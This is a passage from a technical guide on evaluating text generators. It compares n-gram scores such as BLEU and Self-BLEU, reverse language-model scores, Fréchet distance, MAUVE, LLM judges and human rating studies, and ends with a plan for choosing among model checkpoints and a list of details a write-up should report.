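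HUSE needs the probability of each text under the model as users sample from it, which most diffusion language models can't provide. A low score shows that a model is far from human writing, but a high score doesn't prove that it is close, because human ratings are an imperfect substitute for real probabilities. HUSE also takes 4,000 ratings for each setting. Hashimoto and colleagues found that 50 test examples were often enough, and that 10 raters per text were enough for models whose output is easy to recognise, but harder cases need 20 or more.

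### How readers' ratings change with likelihood and diversity

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) measured quality and diversity separately instead of measuring closeness to human writing, because they argue that people make mistakes a perfect model would not imitate.

Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-2 write 100 continuations of equal length for a prompt, ranging from very improbable to very probable under the model. Crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale. Quality rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, and the most probable continuations were very poor. They call this the likelihood trap. It is a direct argument against choosing text by generative perplexity, which keeps improving as text becomes more probable.

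They then compared temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling at five settings each, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The workers rated 30-token continuations of 48 prompts, and the researchers measured diversity by entropy. Sampling from the unmodified model gave the most diverse text and the lowest ratings. At equal entropy, the three methods received similar ratings over a wide range, as Nadeem and colleagues also found. But at low entropy, nucleus sampling was rated highest, followed by top-k and then temperature. Comparing generators at only one level of diversity could miss this difference.

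The study also supports using n-gram counts as a rough measure of diversity. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.80 with distinct-1 and 0.77 with distinct-2 across sentences from GPT-2.

### The case for corpus-BLEU, and the reviews of BLEU

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, a 2021 master's thesis, uses the likelihood trap to argue for corpus-BLEU. It compares corpus-BLEU with generative perplexity and a BERT-based score for the acceptability of each sentence. The text came from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books, with 57 combinations of model and decoding settings.

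All three scores improved as decoding became less random, until it was nearly greedy. Corpus-BLEU then got worse while the other two kept improving. Since human ratings also fall for the most probable text, the thesis argues that corpus-BLEU is the closest of the three to human judgment and recommends it as the measure of quality.

Clipping probably explains the fall. Greedy decoding made the fine-tuned model repeat "I'm not going to tell you what happened" over and over, and the extra repetitions add little to its BLEU score, although they improve generative perplexity.

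The thesis has no human ratings and lists them as future work, which leaves a large gap in the argument. Corpus-BLEU and human ratings both start to fall for near-greedy text, but possibly at different settings, and they may disagree about all the others. Clipping also detects repetition only within a text. One of the thesis's models, trained to avoid repeating itself, had almost no repeated 4-grams within its greedy samples but a Self-BLEU of 0.78, because its stories kept drifting to the same subjects. In Semeniuta and colleagues' study, which had human ratings for nine models, BLEU's rank correlation with those ratings was only 0.28.

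*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. It used thresholds from medicine for judging whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health, counting a correlation of at least 0.85 as high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium. Most correlations were medium or high when BLEU scored whole translation systems, but they were poor for single translations. For other kinds of text generation, they were poor for both whole systems and single texts.

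Even in translation, the correlations varied widely between years of the same contest. From English to German, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Only one of the 34 papers compared whole-system BLEU scores with how well the text helped people do a task, and the correlations it reported were all low or negative. Reiter concluded that BLEU is suitable for quick checks during the development of translation systems, but not for other kinds of system or as the main evidence in a paper.

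Most of these studies compared text with a few correct references, not with a whole corpus, so they don't settle whether corpus-BLEU works for stories, but they give no reason to assume that it does. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a later review of automatic metrics, also reports that studies often find either no correlation with human judgement or inconsistent results. In one comparison it cites, LLM judges did better than older metrics, but their correlations were still low to moderate.

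### Does n-gram novelty predict creativity?

The most detailed comparison of an n-gram measure with human readers is about novelty rather than overlap. Saakyan and colleagues recruited 26 professional writers, either through leading creative-writing programmes or from published writers with a relevant master's degree. They read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction, each about 400 words long, and 50 passages that the open models OLMo (7 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (32 billion) wrote from summaries of the human ones.

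The researchers split each passage at its punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers judged whether each one made sense by itself, fitted the passage and was original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. Including a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the researchers collected 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions. Agreement between writers, corrected for chance, was 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for fit.

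The OLMo models' training data are public, so Saakyan and colleagues could measure each expression's novelty by how rare its word sequences were in that data. In a regression that allowed for differences between writers, passages and sources, the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative rose by a factor of 1.96 with each standard deviation of novelty. That would raise a probability of 5% to about 9%.

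Novelty was still a poor way to find creative expressions. Writers judged the most novel quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time, and 79% of the distinct expressions in that group were not considered creative by any writer. Some of this is because writers marked only 7% of all highlighted expressions as original, so a high rate of failure was likely for any group. But the measure also missed creative expressions, since a quarter of them had below-average novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as a vivid metaphor that hinted at what was to come.

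In human writing, an expression's novelty had no measurable effect on whether it fitted its context. In OLMo's text, each standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds of fitting by about 16%, and in OLMo-2's by about 38%. For example, a writer criticised OLMo-2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" for mixing its metaphors. GPT-5 and Claude showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant, and their novelty figures are imprecise because their training data aren't public.

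For each of the four models, the odds that an expression was judged creative were between 50% and 59% of the odds for human expressions. A developer who rewarded novelty alone might therefore get stranger text rather than more creative text.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text can't be found in a large corpus. Three expert writers had chosen between imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by language models. A higher Creativity Index predicted their choices, but GPT-5's count of original expressions predicted them slightly better, and adding the index to that count did not improve the prediction. Every pair contained one human and one machine text, so the index may only have picked up differences between the two. It might do worse at choosing between two models.

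### How to run your own comparison

1. Choose generators of similar quality, like the ones you will actually have to choose between, and bring them to similar diversity. Very bad generators make the score look more reliable than it is.

2. Give every generator the same prompts and draw the samples at random. Show raters two texts for the same prompt without naming the sources, and randomise which one comes first.

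3. Let raters say that neither text is better. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about the label for one text but agreed more about which of two was better. They had workers label five texts at a time, then compared the labels in pairs and counted equal labels as ties.

4. Test the raters first. Only about a quarter of the 550 workers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed passed their qualification test. Some of the others had misunderstood the labels, and some gave the same answer every time.

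5. Have at least three people rate each pair, to find out how much they agree. Then repeat part of the study with a different group. If the two groups rank the generators differently, the study is too small or the instructions are unclear.

6. Leave out the ties and apply the sign test to the remaining ratings. To compare the raters with the score, count how often they preferred the text with the higher score, and separately check whether the score and the raters favour the same generator overall.

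7. Show raters sets of five to ten texts from each generator and ask about diversity. Check for copying with a search of the training data, not with raters.

The number of ratings depends on how small a preference you want to detect. If raters prefer one generator a fraction p of the time, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / ( 4(p − 0.5)² )

decided ratings, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

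| True preference | Decided ratings |
|---|---|
| 65 to 35 | 90 |
| 60 to 40 | 200 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 |

If 30% of ratings are ties, collecting 780 decided ratings takes about 1,110 ratings in total. The formula also assumes that ratings are independent. If m people rate each pair and their ratings have a correlation of r, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With three raters and a correlation of 0.3, about 1,250 decided ratings are needed instead of 780. For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to add pairs than to add raters per pair.

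The same table applies to the score. If raters prefer the higher-scoring text 55% of the time, it takes about 780 decided ratings to distinguish the score from chance. A rank correlation needs at least five generators, because two rankings of four match perfectly by chance one time in 24. Reiter's minimum was also five.

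## Choosing what to report beside the n-gram score

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for most decisions, and n-gram scores can't show when a generator has stopped writing about most topics. Researchers therefore report other automatic scores alongside n-gram scores, though each of these also has weaknesses.

### Reverse language-model score

The reverse language-model score is the perplexity that a new language model, trained only on the generator's samples, gets on held-out real text. A lower score is better. Caccia and colleagues used this score in their temperature sweeps.

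If the generator produces no text about sport, the evaluator learns nothing about sport and predicts real sports reports badly. The score approximates held-out perplexity, but it also works for diffusion models and other generators whose exact probabilities can't be computed.

Suppose real writing consists of three one-token texts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a generator writes them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An evaluator that learns the generator's frequencies perfectly has a perplexity of 3.54 on real text, compared with 2.83 if the generator matched the real probabilities. Generative perplexity, which here uses the real frequencies to score the generator's text, improves from 2.83 to 2.30.

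Trained models show the same contrast. In Semeniuta and colleagues' experiment on short sentences, samples from SeqGAN-reinforce got slightly better human ratings than the language model's and had lower perplexity under a pretrained scorer (27.1 against 28.7). But SeqGAN-reinforce had a worse reverse score (94.6 against 80.3). The researchers took this as a sign that the GAN wrote slightly better sentences but with much less variety.

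The score takes too much compute to use for tuning. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that it depends on the evaluator's architecture and may favour language models, which learn by the same method as the evaluator. It may also barely penalise gibberish. If a tenth of the samples are gibberish and the evaluator learns to recognise them, its loss on each real document rises by only about ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats.

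### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance compares the embeddings of real and generated texts. A program embeds both sets, calculates the mean and spread of each, and combines them:

FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2) )

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average embeddings of real and generated text. The covariance matrices Σᵣ and Σ_g record how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means the real and generated embeddings have the same average and covariance.

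If each embedding were a single number, the formula would be (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and r and g mark real and generated texts. Suppose real texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.25, and so does one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score detects both faults but doesn't show which one a generator has.

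It also depends only on the mean and spread. If half of the real texts are at −1 and half at +1, a generator whose texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a perfect score, although about two thirds of its texts fall between −1 and +1, where there are no real texts.

The distance is fast to compute, so it is practical for hyperparameter searches. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used it to choose their best models. They found that it was sensitive to sentence length, so they made sure that every model they compared matched the sentence lengths of the real data. Otherwise, a generator could score worse simply because it wrote shorter sentences.

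The choice of embedding model may matter too. Semeniuta and colleagues got similar results from three embedding models when they removed topics from real text. But removing whole topics is a drastic change, and Franca and Tong's rankings of trained generators did depend on the embedding model.

The GAN that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained from scratch shows how much the scores can disagree. Its perplexity on real news was 154, compared with 42 for a maximum-likelihood model. On a larger Wikipedia dataset, the GAN had the better Fréchet distance, but the reverse score suggested that the maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse. A win is weaker evidence when the score was used for tuning.

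### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, replaced the mean and spread with histograms, which can represent distributions of any shape. MAUVE takes five steps:

1. Collect real and generated texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per task.
2. Embed each text with a language model, usually GPT-2 Large.
3. Group all the embeddings, real and generated together, into clusters.
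4. Count the share of real texts, P, and of generated texts, Q, in each cluster.
5. Compare P and Q with mixtures of the two, and reduce the comparisons to one number.

The mixtures are needed because a direct KL divergence is infinite whenever one histogram has an empty cluster that the other uses. For each λ between 0 and 1, the mixture is R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and the program plots the point

( exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R)) )

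where c is a scaling constant. The first coordinate falls when the generator writes text that people wouldn't, and the second falls when it fails to write text that people would. As λ varies, the points trace a divergence curve. MAUVE is the area under it, and 1 means that the histograms match.

Suppose real texts are split evenly between two clusters and every generated text falls in one of them. At λ = 1/2, the mixture R puts weight 0.75 on that cluster and 0.25 on the other, so KL(Q‖R) is 0.288 and KL(P‖R) is 0.144. With c = 5, these give the point (0.24, 0.49).

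MAUVE gives its lowest possible score when no cluster contains both real and generated text. With c = 5, the value Franca and Tong used, the points on the curve are then ((1 − λ)⁵, λ⁵) and the area under it is 1/252, or about 0.004. Several of their nonsense generators received this score, and MAUVE can't rank generators that have reached it.

The curve can distinguish faults that the single score combines. Pillutla and colleagues found that, compared with unrestricted sampling, nucleus sampling from one news model produced slightly less text that people wouldn't write but missed more of what people do write. Developers should therefore publish the curve with the score.

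MAUVE scores from different studies are comparable only if the settings match. On OpenWebText, Franca and Tong found that increasing the number of samples from 128 to 1,024 widened the gap between the best and worst trained generators from 0.36 to 0.62 and moved the model Duo from fourth place to eighth. They also embedded at most 512 tokens of each text, although the texts ran to 1,024, so their scores would not have reflected writing that became incoherent in the second half.

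### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates texts or chooses between them. It assesses the writing directly, whereas distributional metrics only measure resemblance to a reference set. Franca and Tong showed each judge two anonymous texts and asked whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were bad. They ran every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first. They advise against averaging several judges' ratings, since a judge that rarely picks a winner gives all the generators similar ratings.

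LLM judges match human ratings less well on answers of similar quality that divide the raters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 31,250 human annotations of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people rating each example. A developer choosing between two good generators is likely to be comparing such answers.

Judging texts one at a time or in pairs also gives no information about diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. On story prompts, the finished assistants beat the base model in more than 97% of an LLM judge's comparisons, but the average distance between the embeddings of 16 stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to about 0.20.

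### Measuring the diversity of chat models' answers

The n-gram measure in the same study was misleading. Karouzos and colleagues used expectation-adjusted distinct, the corrected count of unique n-grams, averaged over n = 1 to 5. On story prompts, it rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the version trained to reason before answering. That would normally mean much greater diversity, but the trained version varied its wording while telling increasingly similar stories. The base model's low score may partly reflect repetition, because the researchers sampled it at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0.

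In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured whether answers differ in a way that matters to the user. They drew ten answers from each of 20 chat models to 1,100 prompts, and treated two answers as equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. GPT-4o repeatedly recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023, in different words each time, so an n-gram measure would overstate its diversity. When asked to roll an imaginary die, it gave different numbers in nearly the same words, so an n-gram measure would understate its diversity.

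BLEU, ROUGE (another n-gram overlap score) and BERTScore (which compares embeddings) diverged from human judgements of equivalence. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled pairs. Its accuracy on 100 test pairs is 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix, so small differences between models should be treated with caution.

The benchmark reports distinct_k, the number of non-equivalent answers among k samples, and a score that combines it with quality:

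utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer is p, set at 0.8. With ten samples, a model that always gives the same perfect answer scores 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36, with 1.76 distinct answers on average. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave 6.74 distinct answers but scored only 2.81, because many were poor. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones.

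Embedding similarity is the other common measure, and like BLEU, it needs a baseline. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 prompts and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. However, neither study collected matching human answers to show how much similarity is normal.

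Researchers still use n-gram counts for chat models, usually alongside measures of meaning. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports distinct-n and Self-BLEU in an appendix. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) includes BLEU and an n-gram diversity score in a set of measures that the researchers chose in advance, so they couldn't pick the most favorable one later. Simple counts also reveal repeated templates. According to *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), 13.6% of one small model's self-introductions had the same opening once names and numbers were replaced with placeholders.

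Meaning and wording can vary independently. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with the same number by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was almost identical on embeddings of meaning, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but on embeddings of style it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. High lexical diversity also doesn't rule out repetition. In *SlopBench* (2026), every model had greater lexical diversity than the matching human texts, but some repeated their opening phrases heavily.

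### Which measure should decide

| Purpose | Deciding measure | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning hundreds of runs | Held-out perplexity within one model family, otherwise a distributional metric | N-gram scores |
| Choosing a checkpoint | LLM judge on a shortlist | Self-BLEU and perplexity |
| Comparing published models | Several distributional metrics | LLM judge and n-gram scores |
| Claiming that readers prefer a model | People | Diversity and copying |

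Model judges and human raters cost too much to use on hundreds of runs. If 300 runs each needed 200 comparisons in both orders, that would require 120,000 judgments. Perplexity takes little compute and is sound when the runs share a model family, training objective and tokeniser, but it can't be used to choose a temperature. GANs and diffusion models need a score calculated from their samples, and the Fréchet distance takes the least compute of the distributional metrics described here. N-gram scores can flag repetition, but bad text can score well on them too easily for them to be used to pick the best run.

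Checkpoints of one model often have similar perplexity, and the one with the lowest validation loss doesn't reliably produce the best text. A judge can read the text itself, and a shortlist of checkpoints keeps the amount of reading manageable. Because the judge won't notice lost variety, the developer should set a limit on Self-BLEU before seeing the judge's results.

Perplexities and n-gram scores copied from separate papers are rarely comparable. A fair comparison requires drawing new samples from every model and scoring them with the same code and reference text. The write-up should also include at least two distributional metrics that use different embedding models. If these metrics rank different models first, the write-up should report that instead of averaging the scores.

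Only human evaluation can support a claim about what people prefer. A judge model predicts those preferences, and a distributional metric measures how closely generated text resembles a corpus, which readers may not care about.

### A plan for 40 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 40 checkpoints of a model that writes short stories and wants to release one. The human test should use different prompts and reference stories from the first three steps, because a checkpoint chosen from a large set partly fits the data used to choose it.

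1. **Cheap scores.** Draw 1,000 stories from each checkpoint at temperature 1. Calculate held-out perplexity, corpus-BLEU, Self-BLEU and Fréchet distance, and score 1,000 real stories in the same way. Remove checkpoints that repeat themselves far more than real stories do, then keep the five with the lowest Fréchet distance.

Scoring several fresh sets of stories from one checkpoint measures the noise. If their Fréchet distances have a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of 40 identical checkpoints would typically beat their average by 0.011 through luck alone. If the actual best checkpoint's lead over the average is no larger, that is a reason to stop and either draw more samples or choose by perplexity. Another reason to stop is if every checkpoint is far more repetitive than real text, because the problem is then in the training.

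2. **Sweep.** Sample the remaining five at five temperatures each, making 25 sets of stories, and compare them at the diversity of real text. At the matched settings, have an LLM judge compare every pair of checkpoints on 200 prompts in both orders. That makes 10 × 200 × 2 = 4,000 comparisons. Keep the two that the judge prefers.

If the five curves overlap and the judge sees no clear difference, the comparison can stop there. Any of the five will do, and a human test would probably waste money. If the curves cross, the next step is to decide how much diversity the product needs.

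3. **Bad-text control.** Score the output of a 5-gram model, real stories with their sentences shuffled, and one real story repeated 1,000 times. The 5-gram model will probably match real text on BLEU, so the Fréchet distance or the judge must reject it. Stop if any control beats a finalist on the measures that chose the finalists. Those measures can't be trusted, and the selection has to start again with others.

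The next check is to find the longest n-grams that the finalists share with the training data, and to do the same for held-out real stories. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found with this comparison that their GAN shared fewer long n-grams with the training data than real validation text did. Copying much more than real text does is a reason to reject a finalist.

4. **Human test.** Collect 780 decided ratings, the number needed for a true preference of 55 to 45, with a new pair of stories for each rating. The leader needs at least 418 of the 780 to pass the sign test. If neither finalist gets that many, stop and report that the test found no significant preference, then choose by cost or diversity. Adding ratings until one side wins would make a false result more likely. If readers prefer the finalist that the judge ranked lower, publish that result too, and don't rely on the judge for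 the next selection until it has passed a larger test.

### What a write-up must state

N-gram scores depend on so many settings that another team can't reproduce one from its name alone. The table gives possible entries for the story model:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Formula | Average BLEU of separate samples, n = 1 to 4, equal weights |
| Samples | 1,000 stories, one per prompt, first 200 tokens, including duplicates |
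| Generator | Checkpoint 31, temperature 0.8, no top-k limit, no repetition penalty |
| Random seeds | 1 to 1,000 |
| Reference text | 10,000 validation stories, first 200 tokens, no overlap with training stories |
| Tokenisation | Name and version of the tokeniser, capitals unchanged, no end markers |
| Smoothing | Add one to matches and totals for n = 2 to 4 |
| Length penalty | Standard BLEU penalty, using the closest reference length |
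| Self-BLEU | Each sample against the other 999, never against itself |
| Software | Package, version and exact code revision |
| Baselines | Scores for 1,000 real stories and for a 5-gram model, from the same code |
| Selection | Best of 40 checkpoints, chosen on separate prompts |
| Variation | Mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs |

Papers that report a unique n-gram count should also state the values of n and any denominator. Those that report a combined score should give the formula, the weights and each component separately. Papers on diffusion models should add the number of sampling steps and the numerical precision, as Franca and Tong recommend.

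Franca and Tong describe their Self-BLEU as the average BLEU between pairs of samples for n = 2 to 4, but their summary of settings doesn't give the smoothing or tokenisation, so a reader has to look for them in the code. They also kept a record for each set of samples, with a hash of the checkpoint, the code revision and the computing environment. Publishing the samples and the reference text as files lets another team recalculate the score even if the write-up omits a setting.
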